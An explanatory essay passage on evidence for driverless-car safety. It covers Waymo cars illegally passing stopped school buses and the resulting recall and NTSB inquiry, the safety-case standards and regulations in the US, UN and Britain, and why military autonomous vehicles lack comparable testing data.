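### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video showed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Austin's school district reported about 20 violations by Waymos since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled just over 3,000 cars. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already installed by mid-November.

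The buses' cameras recorded more violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Its preliminary report describes a case in which a Waymo sent a remote worker a query about whether a bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The car had detected the bus and sent the right query, but the human check meant as a safeguard failed, so retraining the network would not have prevented that violation.

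Waymo reported no injuries from these incidents, so they did not affect its injury figures. A fleet could pass stopped school buses for years and keep an excellent injury record until a child stepped in front of a car. Finding this kind of fault requires counting violations as well as crashes, along with the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. The published accounts give only the violations, so the rate is unknown. Twenty violations in 200 encounters would be alarming, but 20 in 20,000 might compare well with human drivers.

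With both counts, the repair would be easy to test. If an updated fleet encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that it illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000. A large fleet might do this within a school term. But it would be wrong to gather all of that evidence around real children, because Waymo could stage at least the first few hundred encounters with a hired bus in a car park.

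### What the new rules ask for

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, with Koopman as its main author. It first appeared in 2020, and the third edition dates from 2023. To conform, developers must write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the case should address, but it does not set an acceptable crash rate or a required number of test miles. Developers must also choose *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case remains true in service. A good indicator would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. The standard's weakness is that a developer who never thinks of school buses will not measure this, although an independent assessor might notice the omission.

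The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would make a safety case part of vehicle approval. It combines an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety with tests on tracks and real roads and a duty to report problems in service. The system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main vehicle forum for a vote in June. Regulations adopted in June normally take effect the following January, so manufacturers could not obtain approval under this one in late 2026. The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries recognise such approvals.

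Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Under the Act, a company is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, licensed operators run journeys with nobody in charge on board, and official inspectors investigate incidents. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime, and the Cruise case involved this kind of conduct. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi services from spring 2026.

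A careful and competent driver is a better standard than the average driver, but it is harder to measure because no police database classifies crashes by whether the driver was careful and competent. Regulators will have to combine crash rates with judgements about particular situations. In the cases of a bus with flashing lights and a woman trapped under a car, the right behaviour is easy to state, and regulators don't need statistics to see that the software fell short.

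Waymo cites a later RAND study to argue against waiting for perfect cars. The study modelled early and late introduction and found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for much better ones. The argument is sound once the cars are known to be better than human drivers. Nobody could show that before 2020, and the staged launches assumed it was true while keeping the initial risk small.

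### Why armed forces lack such evidence

DARPA's off-road vehicles covered 396 km in the best-documented of the early RACER experiments. Waymo's fleet drives that far about every 37 seconds. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, they drive more hours in one week than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft would fly in eight years at 200 hours a year each.

Much of the difference is financial. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, so it earns income from the same driving that produces its evidence. An army pays for every hour a vehicle spends on exercise, and it keeps most of its equipment parked in peacetime. It also buys dozens or hundreds of each vehicle, often in several versions, while a driverless taxi company runs thousands of nearly identical cars.

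Armed forces also lack a human benchmark. Police forces and highway agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades, but there is no similar record of how often human drivers damage vehicles per kilometre of unmapped scrub. Without one, a military tester may know the software's failure rate but not whether it is better than the person it replaces.

The greatest obstacle to applying evidence from public roads to military vehicles is that peacetime driving does not resemble war. Waymo's cars drove much the same streets this month as last, and nobody has a reason to make pedestrians harder for the software to detect, whereas an enemy has a reason to deceive a military vehicle. Ellis and colleagues single out government systems in contested surroundings as a case where test accuracy is an especially poor guide. Ukraine's drones are used heavily against a real opponent, but an explosion usually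 destroys the evidence, and the opponent changes tactics before much data accumulates.

Some military tasks are closer to a taxi service. A driverless truck that carried supplies around bases every day could cover a useful number of miles in peacetime, and the army could compare it with soldiers driving the same routes, provided it kept complete records from the first day. This would be good evidence about supply runs on those roads, but the commander of a convoy near the front would still need to know how the trucks behave when an enemy has dug up the road and is jamming the radio.
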